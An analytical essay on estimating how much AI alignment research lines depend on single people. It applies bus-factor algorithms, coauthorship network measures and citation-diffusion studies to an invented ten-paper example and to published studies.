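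The extra data did little to identify the key people either. Engineers named them for eight projects, and in seven of these the two algorithms produced the same list in the same order. The engineers had named 64% of the people on those lists, but the lists included only 39% of everyone they named. The researchers blamed this mainly on a lack of code review data, so the test doesn't settle whether review and meeting data would help if the records were better.

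Two of the 12 engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed thought that teams of fewer than six to eight people have little need for a bus-factor tool, because everyone can already see who does what. Many alignment research lines are smaller than that. Their members probably know who is indispensable, so a formal estimate would mainly help outside funders, who could also get this information by asking the team.

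### From files to papers

We can apply the method to research by treating papers, proofs, datasets and code libraries as files. A paper becomes an orphan when nobody is left who could continue its work. But papers have no log of changes. An author list shows who took part but not who understood what, so we have to make an assumption about who holds the knowledge.

Under Zazworka's rule, any coauthor can carry a paper on. In the ten-paper line, L has the most papers and is removed first, which orphans only papers 1 and 2 because L's other papers all have coauthors. P and Q are then tied at four papers each. Removing P orphans papers 3 and 4, and removing Q then orphans papers 5, 6, 8 and 9. Eight of the ten papers are now orphaned, so the bus factor is 3.

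Now suppose only the main author can continue a paper's work, and L is the main author on papers 1 to 8. Removing L orphans all eight, so the bus factor is 1. The author lists are the same in both cases.

An intermediate assumption may be more realistic, namely that P has learned enough to continue any paper with P's name on it, while Q and R only helped with theirs. Removing L then orphans papers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, which is exactly half. Avelino's algorithm stops only when fewer than half the files still have an author, so it would go on to remove P and give a bus factor of 2. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes a later version that stops at exactly half, which would give 1. Such ties hardly matter in a project with thousands of files, but they can easily decide the result for ten papers.

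| Who can carry a paper on | People removed | Papers orphaned | Bus factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any coauthor | L, P, Q | 8 | 3 |
| The main author, or P on P's own papers | L, P | 9 | 2 |
| Only the main author | L | 8 | 1 |

We can't use Avelino's authorship score to determine whether a second author understands a paper, because researchers fitted its weights to changes in code. If we treat the first author as the paper's creator and credit each author with one change, the first author of a two-author paper scores 4.33 and the second scores 3.23. The second author narrowly misses both thresholds, so only first authors count and the ten-paper line has a bus factor of 1. But if we credited the second author with two changes instead of one, both would count.

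The bus factor also depends on the stopping point. Most of the engineers in the JetBrains survey thought that a project could lose less than 20% of its files before getting into trouble, far below the algorithm's 50%. If two orphaned papers out of ten were enough to put the line in trouble, L's departure alone would make the bus factor 1, even if every coauthor could carry on.

For a line this small, it makes more sense to replace the assumption with evidence, for example by having a funder ask each of the six authors which papers they could extend without L. Some would overestimate themselves, but P and Q have paper 9 to support their answer. The computation is also easier than in software. Zazworka's algorithm tests every possible combination of departures, and Ferreira and colleagues found that it had not finished after three days on 34 of their 35 projects. Six authors form only 63 possible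 groups, which a short script could check.

Counting every item equally would bring back the Homebrew problem. Suppose a line has three technical papers by its lead and 40 short forum posts by 40 different people. Nobody's departure would orphan more than a few items, so the line would look safe even if all the posts depended on the three papers. Equal counting would also treat a code library that every experiment uses as one item among many. Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out that a large software project can be in trouble when nobody is left who understands a single critical module. It is therefore safer to compute a separate bus factor for each thing a research line cannot do without.

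### Whether old papers need a living expert

The algorithm assumes that a file without an author is a problem. This is reasonable for code that people have to keep fixing and adapting, but less so for papers, because a result such as a correct proof stays valid after its authors move on.

Some programmers who replied to Avelino and colleagues said that losing the author of a very stable file is no concern, because nobody will need that person to change it. A developer of the programming language Clojure added that even the original author comes to old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes". If so, a project can lose knowledge of its code even while the author stays. In the JetBrains survey, 76% of respondents thought that knowledge of a file decays. Their median estimate was that half of it is lost in four months, though their answers varied widely. In the researchers' algorithm, knowledge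 halves about every five months, leaving less than 4% after two years.

Researchers probably remember a paper's main idea for much longer than programmers remember the details of a file, but they may forget practical details, such as which settings made an experiment work, nearly as fast as programmers forget a file. Counting an old paper as covered because its author is still around may therefore overstate what people working on the research line still know, and counting it as a loss when the author leaves may overstate the damage.

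A research line that loses its lead mostly loses the ability to produce the next papers. Finished papers matter to that ability only if later work builds on them in ways a reader can't learn from the text, as might happen in an agenda with its own mathematical language. A more useful list of "files" would therefore contain the line's open problems, planned experiments, and the datasets and software that someone has to keep running. The bus factor would then be the number of departures needed to leave more than half of these with nobody able to take them on.

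### TransformerLens

The algorithm needs no such translation for software that alignment researchers share, such as TransformerLens, a library for mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda created the library and Bryce Meyer maintains it, according to the project's own description, as copied in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (*TransformerLens*). There appears to be no published bus-factor estimate for TransformerLens, and probably none for any alignment research line. An estimate for the library would be easy to produce with the free web application presented in *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024), which computes the bus factor of GitHub projects.

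The nearest published figure is a head-count from Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats*, which shows that 36 people submitted 102 proposed changes in a single year. Having many contributors is of little use if nobody has time to review their work. When Meyer became primary maintainer, part-time, many proposed changes had been waiting a long time for a reply. Meyer recounts in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project dealt with all of them within a month and merged about 30, from around 20 people. The project had evidently been short of people to check and accept code, which an algorithm that counts each file's authors would not detect.

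A bus-factor estimate for the library might also credit the wrong people. Meyer's release split one file of nearly 3,000 lines into separate files for its 18 components. Avelino and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can lose a file's history when developers split it. Whoever recorded the split could then appear as the creator of all the new files, and the people who wrote the code could disappear from the estimate.

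### Code that AI systems wrote

All these estimates assume that people understand the code they wrote, which is less certain when they copied it from an AI system. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) tried to find out how much this could change the results. They searched GitHub for code files containing links to ChatGPT conversations and compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer had added. Where there was a match, developers had copied an average of 39% of the code.

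Most of these files came from tiny projects, so Cury and Avelino simulated the effect on 24 popular projects. They used a newer expertise score, which is based on how many lines a developer has added, who created the file, how long it is and how recently the developer changed it. They selected between 10% and 50% of each developer's files at random and deducted 39% of the lines the developer had added to them, as if the developer had learned nothing from those lines.

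Individual scores hardly changed, falling from 2.84 to 2.72 on average in the 50% scenario. Bus factors were more sensitive. Of 120 estimates (24 projects in five scenarios), 87 changed, and all but one of these fell, typically by two people. In the seven projects that started with a bus factor of 7 or below, however, no estimate changed by more than one person. Alignment's shared tools probably resemble these projects more than they resemble Linux.

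The choice of expertise score may matter far more than the AI deduction. Rails, a toolkit for building websites, had a bus factor of 9 in the 2016 study. In the 2025 study, it was 455 before any deduction and 374 after the largest one. Rails may have gained contributors in the meantime, but the new score and different data cleaning probably explain most of the increase.

The simulation covers code that developers pasted in from a chat. Coding agents write and test whole modules on their own, which may weaken the link between authorship and understanding much further. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that they break it altogether. A developer who accepts an agent's module may have studied it closely or not read it at all, and the log looks the same either way. Wheeler concludes that no reweighting, including deductions such as Cury and Avelino's for AI-written lines, can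 make the bus factor reliable, because the log no longer shows who understands the code.

Wheeler predicts that in projects with a lot of AI-written code, the bus factor won't predict how well teams handle unfamiliar failures but a direct measure of understanding will. Nobody can test this yet, since no such measure exists for whole teams, and Wheeler presents no new data. The argument also seems to go too far. We can't tell from the log whether a developer understands a module, but people who accepted and later repaired a module probably still understand it better, on average, than colleagues who never opened it, so authorship would still be some evidence of understanding, though weaker than it used to be.

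The same doubt applies to a paper's main author if an AI system ran the experiments. Wheeler suggests looking instead at what people can do, such as predicting how a system will behave on new inputs or explaining why its designers made a particular choice. A small research line could try this by having P rerun one of L's experiments on a new model without help. It could also check whether work continues while the lead is on holiday. Nine of the 12 engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed had worked on projects where a crucial part depended on so few people that work stalled when they were ill or away.

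## Coauthorship networks and the people who hold them together

A bus factor depends on who could take over each paper. It doesn't measure whether the remaining people have ever worked together, which may determine whether a research line continues as one effort or breaks up into separate projects. A coauthorship network, which links authors who have published together, gives some evidence about this.

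### Building the network

A program builds the network by linking every pair of authors on each paper. A paper by three people produces three links, a paper by ten produces 45, and a solo paper produces none. The ten-paper line has five links: L to P, L to Q, L to R, P to Q, and S to T.

Papers with long author lists create many links between people who barely know each other. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman mapped collaborations in physics, biomedicine and computer science using papers from 1995 to 1999. In one database of high-energy physics, the average author had 173 coauthors in those five years. Newman therefore proposed weighting each link. Each paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the weight of the link between any two of them, as if each author divided their time equally among the others.

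Social science PhD students, including Anna Thieser, mapped AI safety research with a variant of this weighting in *What holds AI safety together?* (2026). They call it Newman's, but they divide by the square root of n − 1 instead of n − 1. The two formulas nearly agree on the ten-paper line because only paper 6 has more than two authors.

| Link | Joint papers | Weight with 1/(n − 1) | Weight with 1/√(n − 1) |
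|---|---|---|---|
| L–P | 3, 4, 6 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| L–Q | 5, 6, 8 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| P–Q | 6, 9 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| L–R | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S–T | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Newman's formula and the square-root version differ greatly for large teams. On a paper with 101 authors, each person has 100 links, whose weights add up to 1 under Newman's formula and 10 under the square-root version. The square-root version therefore gives that paper as much weight in a person's network as ten two-author papers. This matters for the AI safety map, whose 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper.

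Mistaken identities also do more damage in a network than in a simple count. Newman found a "T. Suzuki" with 1,697 biomedical papers in five years, who was probably several people with the same surname and initial. If a program merges two people from unrelated groups, they look like one person who connects those groups. If it splits one person into two, as can happen with forum usernames, it may hide a real connection.

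### Betweenness and simulated removal

A connected component is a set of people who can all reach one another by following links. The ten-paper line has two components, {L, P, Q, R} and {S, T}.

Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of links between two other people. The person gets one point for each pair whose shortest chain includes them. If two chains tie for shortest, someone on only one of them gets half a point.

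L is the only author in the ten-paper line with a betweenness score above zero. The shortest paths from P to R and from Q to R both run through L, which gives L a score of 2. P and Q are linked directly, so they don't need L to reach each other, and S and T are linked only to each other.

We can also use the weights to find shortest paths, by treating strong links as short distances. Newman defines distance as one divided by the weight, so P and Q are 0.67 apart directly and 0.8 apart through L. The direct route is shorter, so L's score is still 2. Without paper 9, the direct distance would be 2, so the shortest path would run through L and L's score would rise to 3. Paper 9, the only one P and Q wrote without L, therefore affects L's weighted betweenness. It doesn't affect the unweighted version, because paper 6 already links P and Q.

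A removal simulation deletes someone from the network and checks what is still connected. Deleting L splits {L, P, Q, R} into {P, Q} and {R}, so the largest component shrinks from four of the six authors to two of the remaining five. Deleting any other author splits nothing. S and T were already separate from the other four, so L's departure isn't the cause.

Both methods fail for people who work alone. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who wrote 644 papers, 643 of them without a coauthor. If L had written all ten papers alone, the network would be a single point with a betweenness of 0, and removing it would disconnect nobody, even though all the work was L's. Some of alignment's theoretical lines come close to this, so a low score there does not rule out key-person dependence.

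### A map of 200 AI safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?* covers papers from 2015 to 2025 by authors at 363 institutions. To represent what people in the field regard as its canon, Thieser and her colleagues started from landmark papers and added others they found by following X and the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in Hendrycks' textbook.

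More than 95% of the authors are in a single component. Academic and company researchers form distinct clusters within it, and people with several affiliations tend to connect them. These people make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career rather than moving from graduate school to a company or nonprofit.

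The two percentages are less striking than they look. An author with only one paper in the collection always has a betweenness of 0, because that paper already links all their coauthors to each other. Such an author also has little chance to show different affiliations. People with at least two papers are therefore more likely to have both a betweenness above 0 and several affiliations, so some of the overlap would appear even if changing jobs gave no one new connections. Comparing people with several affiliations to other authors with the same number of papers would be more informative.

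The figures also imply that "above the 75th percentile" covers much less than a quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454, and 60% of that is 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. This is probably because most authors are tied at a betweenness of 0, so the group above the threshold may be everyone with nonzero betweenness.

People who change sectors could still plausibly provide many of the connections. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which examined AI preprints, found that academic and industry authors write together far less often than they would if they chose coauthors at random. When few papers have coauthors from both sectors, a person who has published in both will lie on many of the paths between them.

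Readers of the study mostly objected to the choice of papers. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the collection to 400–500. These programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, which might explain why universities appear so central. Another reader wanted a much larger and less selective collection, to see whether the results changed. A third noted that around 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the collection, so a collection built from citations would cover a very different population.

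Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions, and agreed that comparing it with a larger collection would be an important check. The team had avoided keyword searches because they feared distorted results in a field whose researchers come from many disciplines. They had also considered citations, but it is hard to allow for the age of papers in a fast-moving field, and a citation can express either agreement or criticism. Thieser also accepted the point about fellowships. Fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation, and the team planned to check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other links to fellowships.

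The selection probably makes the field look more connected than it is. A search for a prominent researcher's papers returns papers that share an author, so they are automatically linked. Landmark papers also tend to come from large teams. Keyword searches can give a very different result. In *Networks of the Future*, Zhou and Karaman searched for research on teams of humans and AI systems, and only 19% of the 2,860 authors they found were in the largest component, with the rest scattered over 474 others. That subject may really be more fragmented, but the contrast is large enough that the 95% figure needs checking against the larger, less selective collection that one reader suggested.

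### The gap between safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) uses a much larger collection with explicit rules for inclusion. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They excluded preprints, so the collection misses much of alignment's theoretical work.

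They labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed by keyword matches. An author counted as mixed after a single match from the other side. For the author network, they kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51% of whom were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one of the two communities. The figure is 73.5% among links involving a safety author and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities is counted in each group's figure but only once in the overall figure. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1% excludes more than half of the people in the network, including those most likely to collaborate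 across the two communities.

They also measured what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors passes through the people with the most coauthors. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the corresponding figure in the results is for authors.

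To see what was special about the divide, Roytburg and Miller repeated the calculation on two kinds of randomised network. In one, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they randomly rearranged the links but kept each person's number of coauthors.

| Network | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
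| Rearranged links | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The shuffled and actual networks are similarly concentrated. The differences are statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. A few people with many coauthors would lie on most of the paths between almost any two groups we defined.

Roytburg and Miller conclude from a removal simulation that exchange between the safety and ethics communities is extremely fragile. When they removed the 100 authors with the most coauthors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. The same happened in both randomised networks, probably because those 100 included everyone in the top 1%. A more informative result came from removing 400 authors, nearly 9% of the network, which raised the share of collaborations within a single community from 83.1% to 90.7%. Losing these people would therefore separate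 safety from ethics further, but the simulation doesn't identify which research lines within safety would stall.

### Connected fields with fragile lines

A field's coauthorship network can be very hard to break up even if many of its research lines each depend on one person. Suppose a field has 50 lines, each with a lead and four students. Each student has written only two-author papers with their own lead, and the leads have written many papers with one another, so all 250 people are in one component. If one lead leaves, the largest component still contains 98% of those who remain, but that lead's four students lose their only links, and no two of them have ever written a paper together.

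Computer science seems to have a similar structure. *Collaboration in computer science* (2010) used a network of about 700,000 authors, 85% of whom were in the largest component. In a simulation, removing the 1% of authors with the most coauthors (at least 54 each) reduced that share only to 81%. Reducing it to below 10% required removing about 12% of all authors, starting with the best connected. The study concluded that star collaborators are probably very influential in their own communities but do not hold the whole field together. A removal simulation on the whole field would therefore miss the damage to those communities.

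Newman found a sign of this local dependence in physics, where on average 64% of the shortest paths between a physicist and the rest of the network passed through a single collaborator, and another 17% passed through a second. If the first collaborator left, most physicists could probably still reach the others, but by longer routes. In the ten-paper line, R can reach the others only through L.

The 95% figure for AI safety could hold whether every research line depends on its lead or none does, so we should run these calculations separately for each line.

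Someone can also be important to a network without leading anything. Suppose R and S add an eleventh paper to the ten-paper line, joining its two components. L's betweenness rises from 2 to 6, because L now lies between P and Q on one side and R, S and T on the other. R's rises from 0 to 6, because R now lies between L, P and Q on one side and S and T on the other. R ties with L after writing two of the eleven papers, compared with L's eight.

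Real rankings show the same mismatch. In Newman's data, the most prolific astrophysicist and the most prolific condensed-matter physicist were outside the top ten for betweenness in their fields. In high-energy theory, however, the same person ranked first in both output and betweenness. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026), which studied a network built around one institution, also found only partial overlap between the people with the most prestigious collaborators and those with the highest betweenness.

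A broker's departure may greatly affect how ideas travel between groups. A statistician who has helped three alignment teams might be the only link between them, but each team could continue its own programme and hire another statistician. Anyone using betweenness to find key people should therefore check what kind of work gives a person a high score.

### What happened after real deaths

All these simulations delete a person and leave everyone else's links as they were. In *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2011) studied what coauthors did after the unexpected deaths of 21 accomplished American life scientists. For each scientist, they mapped the network of coauthors in the last five years of the scientist's life, then the same coauthors' publications over the next five years.

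The networks appeared to collapse after a scientist died. The scientist and their direct coauthors had an average of 28.2 links before the death, and the coauthors had 4.6 afterwards, a drop of 84%. The loss of the scientist's own links, one to each of about 11.6 coauthors, explains only part of this drop. A removal simulation would have left 16.7 links. The other 12 disappeared because coauthors who had worked together before the death did not publish together afterwards.

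Liu and colleagues then did the same calculation for eminent scientists who had not died. They deleted each scientist from his or her own network at a comparable career stage and compared the two five-year periods. The living scientists' coauthors also became less connected. Between the 21 scientists who died and 42 living ones, there was no significant difference in the number of people, the number of links, or either of two measures of how closely connected the people were. The same was true of wider networks that included the coauthors' other collaborators. These had grown after the deaths, from an average of 82 people to 105.

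The likely reason is that most collaborations are short. In a separate sample of 5,000 scientists, Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of collaborations lasted more than a year. They conjectured that published collaborations are traces of a larger, hidden network of people who know one another and could work together, and that scientists find new collaborators in this network when a collaboration ends.

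If that is right, a removal simulation on a fixed network makes two opposite errors. It keeps every link between the remaining people, although many of them would have stopped working together anyway, and it adds no new links. For the ten-paper line, the simulation leaves P and Q together and R alone. But P and Q might never write another paper together, and R, who may have met P through L, might start a project with P the following month.

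The simulation also lacks a comparison with what would have happened if the person had stayed, which the definition of dependence expresses as the difference between W1 and W0. Liu and colleagues use living scientists to estimate what would have happened without the deaths. Without that estimate, the 84% drop would have been attributed to the deaths.

However, this result doesn't establish that stars don't matter. With 21 deaths and 42 controls, the test would usually detect only a fairly large effect, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The scientists who died were also not especially well connected. They averaged 35 collaborators over their careers, compared with 57 for the living group and 32 for medical school faculty in general. Liu and colleagues explain that these scientists died early in their careers and would probably have caught up, but their deaths were still a mild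 test of what happens when a network loses its hubs.

A similar pattern of links also doesn't mean that the work was unaffected. Mohnen (2022) found in *Stars and Brokers* that medical scientists published less after a star's death if they had relied on the star for access to other researchers. Their annual output was 10% lower for each standard deviation of reliance. So a person's position in a network can matter even if the surviving coauthors find new partners.

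The recovery may also carry over poorly to alignment. Biomedicine is a large field, and Liu and colleagues drew on a roster of more than 112,000 faculty members. The members of a three-person alignment line have far fewer potential colleagues who know their subject. More importantly, the study followed people rather than topics. If P, Q and R all joined other groups after L left, their networks might grow even as work on the line ended. To tell whether the line itself had recovered, we would have to count only the links from new papers in that line and compare them with those in a similar line whose lead had stayed.

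Dating the coauthorship links would improve the simulations even before anyone is removed from the network. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) tested what happens when links expire unless the two authors publish together again. Densely connected networks hardly changed, but in one topic the largest component began to fragment when links lasted only two or five years. A map of AI safety that covers 2015 to 2025 and never drops a link may therefore show connections that ended years ago. For a small research line, a funder could ask which pairs still work together.

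## Who cites the work, and how far it spreads

Coauthorship shows who has worked with a lead, but people can learn a method and build on it without coauthoring a paper with the lead. Citations give some evidence of who has done this. If only the lead and their collaborators cite a line's papers, there may be nobody else who knows the work well enough to continue it.

### Splitting the citations

Suppose 20 papers cite a research line. The lead is an author of 6 of them. Another 8 don't include the lead but include at least one of the lead's past coauthors. The remaining 6 include neither, so they count as independent. The line's independent uptake is the share of citing papers that are independent, which here is 6/20, or 30%.

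Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011) used a similar split in *A small world of citations?* to study 2.6 million papers. A paper with several authors can fit several categories, so they put each citation in the closest category that applied. If P and a newcomer write a paper that cites L, the citation therefore counts as a collaborator's. A citation of L by S and T counts as independent uptake, even though S and T work on the same line.

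Wallace and colleagues treated people as collaborators only if they had published together within two years of the citing paper. Without such a limit, someone who wrote one paper with the lead ten years ago would count as a collaborator forever. Dates also matter when readers become colleagues. If someone cites the lead in 2023 and first works with the lead in 2026, the 2023 citation was independent, but a rule that ignores dates would reclassify it as a collaborator's. A lead who recruited enthusiastic readers would then appear to lose independent uptake.

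*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free web tool that does much of this automatically for a single researcher. The tool's strict score is the percentage of citations from people with no detected link to the researcher. Its second score adds partial credit, such as 0.2 for a citation by a direct coauthor and 0.5 for one by a coauthor's coauthor. If the 6 independent papers have no link of any kind to the lead, the invented line's strict score is 6 / 20 = 30% and its second score is (8 × 0.2 + 6) / 20 = 38%.

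Alam interprets the gap between the scores as a sign of dependence on an inner circle, and a gap below 3 points as a sign of overwhelmingly external impact. This interpretation can be badly wrong because self-citations get no credit in either score. If the lead had written all 20 citing papers, both scores would be 0, and the gap of 0 would be read as overwhelmingly external impact. The strict score is therefore a safer measure than the gap. Alam also acknowledges that the weights are untested and that nobody has checked the scores against people's reasons for citing.

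The tool also excludes citations from people at the researcher's own institution. This is useful for alignment because a colleague at the same company may have seen the lead's code and internal notes without coauthoring a paper with them. That colleague might be a good successor, but the company could end the research line and reassign them both. The tool is hard to apply to a research line mainly because it starts from a person. If we entered L's identifier, it would include L's papers on other subjects and leave out papers 9 and 10.

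Some databases use "independence" to mean something other than independence from the lead. The "citation independence" figure in *Scilit with the Integrated Impact Indicator Assessment* (2026) counts citing papers that don't also cite the original paper's references, so a paper by the lead's own student could count.

### How independent the collaborators are

The 8 papers by collaborators are hard to interpret, because collaborators are the people most likely to take over from the lead but may not be able to work without them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) developed measures of mentees' independence from their mentors, using more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. One is the share of a mentee's topics on which the mentor has never published. Others show how much of the mentee's coauthorship network consists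 of the mentor and the mentor's collaborators.

The network measures are easy to apply to a research line. In the ten-paper line, none of L's three collaborators has a coauthor from outside L's circle. The topic measure is less suitable, because a former student who works only on new topics would get the highest possible score for independence despite having left the line.

Xing and colleagues found that mentees who collaborated too much with their mentors later had less citation impact, while those who worked with their mentors' other collaborators had more. However, the study included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it provides little evidence about students who quit early. A highly cited former student also may not have continued the mentor's line of research.

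### What share is normal

Self-citation is common everywhere. *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025) found that it accounts for 16% of the citations received by the average author with ten or more papers, and for more among authors with few citations per paper. Wallace and colleagues looked at reference lists instead. They found that about 20% of references in the natural sciences, and 10% in the social sciences and humanities, were to papers that shared an author with the citing paper. (Their abstract has the two percentages the other way round.)

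The invented lead wrote 6 of the 20 citing papers, or 30%, which looks high by comparison. But with only 20 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Independent uptake is also 6 out of 20, so its interval is the same.

Probably no single benchmark suits every line. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (2026) found that authors' tendency to cite themselves varied considerably even between topics in one subfield, and that a topic's age was the most consistent correlate of such differences. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work showing that self-citations level off three to four years after publication, while other people's citations continue for longer. A line's independent uptake will therefore tend to rise as its papers age, even if nobody new becomes able to carry it on, so comparisons make most sense between lines of similar age.

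Some outside citations may also depend on the lead. According to *Billions at Stake* (2025), Fowler and Aksnes found that each self-citation led to roughly three additional citations over five years. Self-citation may not have caused the whole increase, because authors with active research programmes may both cite themselves more and attract more readers. But if it caused part of the increase, the work would receive fewer outside citations once the lead stopped publishing.

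### Citations to the founding papers

Independent uptake depends on who wrote the citing papers, not on which of the line's papers they cite. Suppose the ten-paper line has 200 citations, with 70 each for papers 1 and 2 and 60 for the other eight combined. L's two founding papers then have 70% of the citations, but independent uptake would still be 100% if people with no connection to L wrote all the citing papers.

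This kind of concentration can last long after a line has many contributors, because newcomers cite the founding paper to show which problem they are working on. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* found that existing citations attract new ones more strongly in some topics than in others, with age again the most consistent correlate. This fits an older theory that research communities start small and open, then concentrate recognition on fewer people as they mature. A lead's large share of all citations may therefore mostly reflect that the lead came first. To check whether the line still relies on the lead's ideas, we could count only citations to papers from the past two or three years and see how many of those papers the lead wrote.

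### The diffusion index

The three-way split treats everyone outside the lead's circle alike, whether they work in a neighbouring group or in another discipline on another continent. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) measured distance on a continuous scale for 28,504 biomedical subfields, each a set of papers on similar topics.

They first made two maps of the biomedical literature with a model designed to place texts with similar words close together. For the social map, they gave the model author lists instead of words, so papers are close if the same people wrote them or if their authors share collaborators. For the topical map, they used the subject headings that librarians assign to papers. The distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their positions, so it is 0 for papers in the same direction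 and 1 for papers at right angles.

A subfield's diffusion in a given year is the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them in that year or the year before. Suppose that, on the social map, the lead's 6 citing papers are at a distance of 0.05, the collaborators' 8 at 0.2 and the 6 independent ones at 0.8:

(6 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.34

If the independent papers came from a neighbouring group at a distance of 0.4, diffusion would fall to 0.22, but independent uptake would stay at 30%.

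Kang and colleagues illustrate the index with two papers. A 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group reported that the human heart contains stem cells that might repair it. A 2000 paper helped found cancer immunotherapy, which treats cancer by removing restraints on the immune system.

| | Heart stem cells (2002) | Cancer immunotherapy (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
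| Share received in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Correlation of social distance with time | 0.005 | 0.470 |
| Correlation of topical distance with time | 0.029 | 0.482 |

After five years, the stem-cell paper had about 490 citations and the immunotherapy paper had about 290. But the stem-cell paper never spread much further from its origins, while increasingly distant groups cited the immunotherapy paper. Researchers outside Anversa's network questioned the stem-cell claims, and Anversa was forced out of Harvard in 2015. In 2018, Harvard and its affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. That same year, two pioneers of immunotherapy won a Nobel Prize.

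Kang and colleagues chose these papers already knowing how they had turned out. The correlations also use citations up to 2019, so we can't tell from them whether the index would have separated the two papers in, say, 2007.

### Does low diffusion predict collapse?

The main analysis is a much better test. For each subfield and year, Kang and colleagues calculated the change in annual citations from two years earlier, then standardised it by the subfield's usual variation. They counted a subfield as collapsed if this figure was among the lowest 0.5% of all values and its citations kept declining on average afterwards. Because each subfield had many years in which this could happen, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed at some point.

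By age 20, 22.5% of subfields in the lowest tenth for social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1% of those in the highest tenth. After adjustment for age, size, growth, citation counts and several other factors, a drop in social diffusion from one standard deviation above the mean to one below raised the odds of collapse by 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The same drop in topical diffusion raised the odds by 50%.

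Kang and colleagues conclude that social diffusion matters more than topical diffusion, but this depends on how they drew the subfields. The preprint version of the study, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023), has a supplement that repeats the analysis with other boundaries. Converting its coefficients into the same two-standard-deviation drop gives these results:

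| How the subfields were drawn | Rise in odds, social | Rise in odds, topical |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74% | 50% |
| Nearest papers on the topical map, same size | 27% | 68% |
| Nearest papers on the topical map, double size | 43% | 78% |
| Original method, each paper in one subfield only | 39% | 44% |

Low social diffusion and low topical diffusion are both associated with collapse in every version, so the basic finding is fairly solid. The 74% figure is the largest of the four estimates for social diffusion, and topical diffusion is the better predictor in the other three versions.

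The researchers also tested a measure close to the lead's presence share: the share of a subfield's papers that star scientists had written. Subfields with a larger share were more likely to collapse, but the relationship is weak. Under the fitted model, a subfield with an average star share of 15% had about a 16% chance of collapse, and one with a star share of 50% had about a 22% chance. This analysis didn't adjust for size, age or any other factor.

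Concentration of citations on a few papers did not clearly signal a higher risk of collapse. In the main analysis, subfields whose recent citations went to fewer papers had lower odds of collapse. Concentration over a subfield's whole history was linked to higher odds, but that link was uncertain.

### Losing attention and losing a lead

This study defines a collapse as a sudden fall in citations. A research line can lose its lead without one, because other people may keep citing the lead's papers for years after new work stops, or citations may fall too slowly to meet the definition. A collapse can also happen while the lead is still there. Work often continues after a collapse. Papers in 83% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants afterwards.

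The analysis adjusted for the early deaths of star scientists, which allows a rough check on whether collapse reflects dependence. After a star's death, the odds of collapse were about 13% lower than in comparable subfields whose star had survived, with an interval from 26% lower to 3% higher, so there is no sign that losing the star made collapse more likely. The adjustment was only a control, but the result is a good reason not to treat collapse as a proxy for dependence.

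The link between diffusion and collapse is also only a correlation. Kang and colleagues suggest that when a popular finding doesn't spread, outsiders have tried to build on it and failed. That may be right, but the index would be just as low if no outsider had tried. Technical language might also keep diffusion low. The abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that other fields adopt research less widely when it uses more technical terms. An agenda with its own mathematics, such as the learning-theoretic one, might therefore have low diffusion even if its results are sound, and its lead could be hard to replace for the same reason.

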